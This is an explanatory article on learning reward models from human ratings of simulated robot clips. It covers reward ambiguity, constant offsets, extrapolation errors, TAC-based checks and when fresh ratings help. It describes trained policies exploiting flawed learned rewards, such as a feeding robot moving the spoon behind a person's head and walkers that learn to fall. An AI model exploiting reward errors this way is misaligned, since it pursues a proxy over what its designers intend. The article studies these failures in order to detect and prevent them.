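People who rate or compare clips judge only the clips they see, and they judge each clip as a whole. Policy training then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, which may not appear in any clip. A reward model can therefore match almost every rating and still lead a robot to learn the wrong behaviour.

### One label for a whole clip

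A rating constrains the sum of a clip's rewards, but not how the reward model divides that sum among the steps. Suppose people rate clips of Hopper in which every hop is a crouch followed by a leap. Reward A gives one point for each leap, and reward B gives one point for each crouch. A clip with three hops has a return of 3 under both, so the two rewards fit any set of ratings of these clips equally well.

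They come apart once the robot crouches without leaping. If a hop takes ten steps and a crouch alone takes five, the returns over 50 steps are:

| Behaviour | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Five hops | 5 | 5 |
| Ten crouches, no leap | 0 | 10 |

An agent trained on reward model B learns to bob up and down on the spot. A reward model that gives half a point for each movement assigns both behaviours a return of 5, so training doesn't favour hopping over bobbing. More clips of hopping wouldn't help, but a clip of bobbing labelled "bad" would be evidence against B. The same problem arises with any change to the reward that adds up to zero over every rated clip.

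Shorter clips would leave less to guess, but people need context to judge them. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and that people took a while just to understand very short ones. Kharyal and colleagues chose longer clips for Hopper because 50 steps were too few to judge, although they note that much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder.

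People may not judge a clip by its sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car near a wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would probably prefer the second. The paper proposes that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. In a simulated grid world, a model based on regret predicted human comparisons better than one based on sums, and led to better policies.

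That study used comparisons, but someone rating a single clip could also take into account what is likely to happen after it ends. If a clip ends with the walker striding well but about to topple, a rater may call it "bad". A reward model that treats the rating as a sum of the rewards within the clip then has to lower the reward for something in it, possibly the striding.

### The missing constant

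Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change the pairwise, RbRL or R4 losses if the clips are equally long. It can change the policy when a fall ends the episode, because the total added then depends on how long the agent stays upright.

If every step earns +0.5, a walker that falls at step 20 gets a return of 10, and one that lasts 200 steps gets 100. If every step earns −0.5, the returns are −10 and −100, so the agent does better by falling. The next table adds a walker that strides, which earns 0.3 more per step than one that shuffles on the spot but falls at step 100 half the time. The walker that falls at step 20 earns the same per step as the one that shuffles. The figures ignore discounting.

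| Reward per shuffling step | Fall at step 20 | Shuffle for 200 steps | Stride, average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −10 | −100 | −30 |
| +0.5 | 10 | 100 | 120 |
| +2 | 40 | 400 | 345 |

All three rewards fit ratings of equal-length clips equally well, but the agent maximizes the one in the first row by falling, the one in the second by striding and the one in the third by shuffling.

Factors unrelated to the task, such as the network's initial weights or a penalty on large outputs, determine which constant training settles on. R4 has such a penalty. When clips have equal length, it favours a constant that makes the average prediction zero, so below-average clips tend to have negative returns. If falling ended the episode, a walker that was still worse than the average clip could then increase its return by falling. This didn't matter in Kharyal and colleagues' online tests because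 episodes had a fixed length.

One remedy, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests, is to treat the task as if it continued after the fall, with a reward of zero at every further step. A 200-step clip with an early fall might then have 20 ordinary steps and 180 steps with zero reward. Adding $c$ to the reward of each ordinary step raises this clip's return by $20c$ and that of a clip without a fall by $200c$, so the ratings can now constrain $c$. For example, if all ordinary steps earn the same reward $r$ and a person rates the clip without a fall higher, then $200r > 20r$, so $r$ must be positive. This only works if raters see some clips in which the episode ends early.

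The 2023 paper suggests that researchers often remove early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, partly because learning from sums otherwise works poorly. Wu and colleagues' regression loss also sets a level, but that level depends on the numbers the designer assigns to the labels.

### Behaviour that nobody rated

Rose and colleagues point out that people typically give RbRL its ratings early in training, so most of the rated clips show the walker stumbling and falling. As the walker improves, it reaches states that no rater has seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Policy training makes this worse because it steers the policy toward the states with the highest predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high only because of errors in the reward model.

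*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) analyses mathematically how bad a policy can be if it is optimal for a learned reward, given the reward model's average error over a data distribution. If the data cover every state and action, a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a bad policy. This can happen when some bad policy keeps to states and actions that are rare enough in the data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

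A reward model can have a low average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the steps in the data show the walker diving forward. The reward model is exactly right about the other 99%, but it gives diving a reward of 1 when it deserves 0. Its average error is only 0.01, yet a policy trained on it would dive whenever it could. To guarantee an error below 0.01 on the diving steps, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. When the true reward is hidden, researchers can only measure the model's agreement with the labels, which is a weaker test.

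### Accurate rewards that trained poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in experiments. The experiments used comparisons of whole trajectories rather than ratings, but a reward model trained on ratings also has to extrapolate. The main tasks were Reacher and two in which a simulated assistive robot feeds a person or scratches an itch.

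To get varied behaviour, the researchers replaced between 0 and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program correctly compared all pairs among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained a policy on it for a million steps. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
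|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they were poorly trained to maximise it. In Reacher, the failed policy had a return of 45 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward had a return of only 3 under the same learned reward.

In the Reacher data, fast joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward, so the arm learned to spin faster than in any training trajectory. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to assign higher reward to movement further in that direction, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

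A crude learned reward can still have high test accuracy, because many of the test pairs compare skilled behaviour with almost random behaviour. The pairs also come from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data, so they don't test the reward on unfamiliar behaviour such as a fast spin.

The inputs to the reward model also affected performance. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Hiding the food from the reward model reduced feeding success from 97% to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Human raters create a similar problem when they judge something in the video that the reward model's inputs leave out.

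One simulated teacher got less than 3% of the comparisons wrong. The reward models trained on its answers were at least as accurate on held-out test pairs as those trained on perfect answers, but their policies did far worse. In one feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards. On the training trajectories, the reward trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour that the policy learned (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are small and come from three runs, but they fit the explanation that the errors lie mostly outside the training data.

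The researchers also tried penalising the policy for behaviour that differed from the training data. This made performance worse, because the agent exploited errors in the penalty as well. They think other penalties might still work.

### Checking a reward before training on it

The easiest check is to test the reward model on held-back ratings. It is better to hold back whole clips than individual pairs, because a clip that appears in both training and test pairs makes the test too easy. A harder test would be to train the reward model on early clips and test it on later ones, which is closer to what policy training requires.

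*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, measures how well a reward orders clips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. A TAC of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the order is completely reversed.

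Their example has four options for a self-driving car: driving safely, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. The reward is 10 for safe driving, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so the gamble's expected reward is $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$. This ranks the gamble above parking, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the TAC is $(5-1)/6=0.67$.

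Ties in the ratings lower the highest possible TAC. Suppose four clips have the labels "good", "ok", "ok" and "bad", and predicted returns of 9, 7, 6 and 2. The reward orders all five untied pairs correctly, but the tie between the "ok" clips lowers the TAC to $5/\sqrt{5\times6}=0.91$. For 100 clips spread evenly over four classes, a reward that gives every clip a different return can score at most 0.87, and with two classes at most 0.71. A TAC of 0.7 may therefore be nearly perfect or fairly poor, depending on the number of classes.

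TAC can't detect a wrong constant from equal-length clips either, so the test set should include early falls at their natural length. The 2025 paper also recommends varied trajectories, because clips of similar behaviour can't reveal errors in other kinds of behaviour. In its small grid world, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a walker can fail in many more ways.

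TAC seems to help people choose rewards. In the same paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions, and picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Rewards from the six people who saw TAC scores led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain.

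A higher TAC doesn't always mean a better policy. Kharyal and colleagues measured TAC against the environment reward for five methods. On the walking task, ranking the methods by TAC gave the same order as ranking them by final return. On Cheetah, PEBBLE's reward had a TAC of 0.88 and R4's only 0.60, yet R4 ended with a much higher return. This may be because TAC counts every pair of trajectories equally, so a reward can have a high TAC if it ranks poor trajectories correctly but the best ones wrongly. Each method's TAC was also measured on different trajectories, those encountered during its own training.

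The 2026 paper also turns TAC into a training loss for comparisons, called Soft-TAC:

$$L=1-\mathbb{E}\big[y\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two predicted returns, $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on which clip the person preferred, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. Muslimani and colleagues report that it matched or beat the usual cross-entropy loss on three tasks. But once training maximises TAC, a high TAC on the training pairs is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good. A fair check then needs new clips, preferably of new behaviour.

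The most direct test of a learned reward is to freeze the final version and train a new agent on it, as Kharyal and colleagues did in their offline experiments. An agent that learns online trains on a reward that keeps changing, so its success doesn't show that the final reward would work from the start. The 2025 TAC paper warns that this test takes a lot of computation and that designers can end up fitting a reward to one algorithm. To reduce that risk, Muslimani and colleagues trained three algorithms with many settings and ten seeds in their grid world. Doing the same for a simulated walker would take a lot of computation.

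If a new agent trained on the learned reward fails, its predicted return can be compared with that of a clip people consider good. The reward is wrong if the failed behaviour has the higher predicted return, but if the good clip does, the policy training has probably failed. In Tien and colleagues' Cheetah experiment with their largest dataset, the policy reached only about a third of the expert's true return, yet the expert still had the higher predicted return.

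### More ratings or fresher ones

More ratings of the same kinds of clips help when the existing labels are noisy or sparse, because random mistakes average out and the reward model can learn which features matter. But the extra ratings can't correct errors in the predicted reward for behaviour that never appears in the clips.

Both effects appear in Tien and colleagues' results. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, it raised success only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13 to −43, although test accuracy improved. The 67-fold increase in comparisons came from only eight times as many trajectories, because Tien and colleagues compared every pair.

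Fresh ratings help more when the policy has moved away from the behaviour people judged. The clearest evidence is still a 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues, which changed when the comparisons were collected but not how many there were. The test produced a Pong agent that played very long rallies.

Collecting new comparisons during training does not always fix these errors, however. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original data, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They don't explain why. Perhaps the policy exploited a new error each time an old one was corrected, or the reward model still relied on the irrelevant inputs.

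The 2026 evidence is mixed too. In Kharyal and colleagues' experiments, QPA, which collects preferences about recent behaviour, beat the other two preference methods on the walking task but came last on both Quadruped tasks. In R4, the simulated teacher always rated clips from the 50 most recent trajectories. These methods also differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of timing.

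Someone with a limited budget could rate a small sample of clips from the current policy and compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on older held-out clips. If accuracy is poor on both, more ratings of any varied behaviour should help. If it is poor only on the new clips, the rest of the budget should go to rating more clips from the current policy. If it is good on both but the gait is still bad, the problem may be the raters' standard or the policy training, and more ratings may not help.
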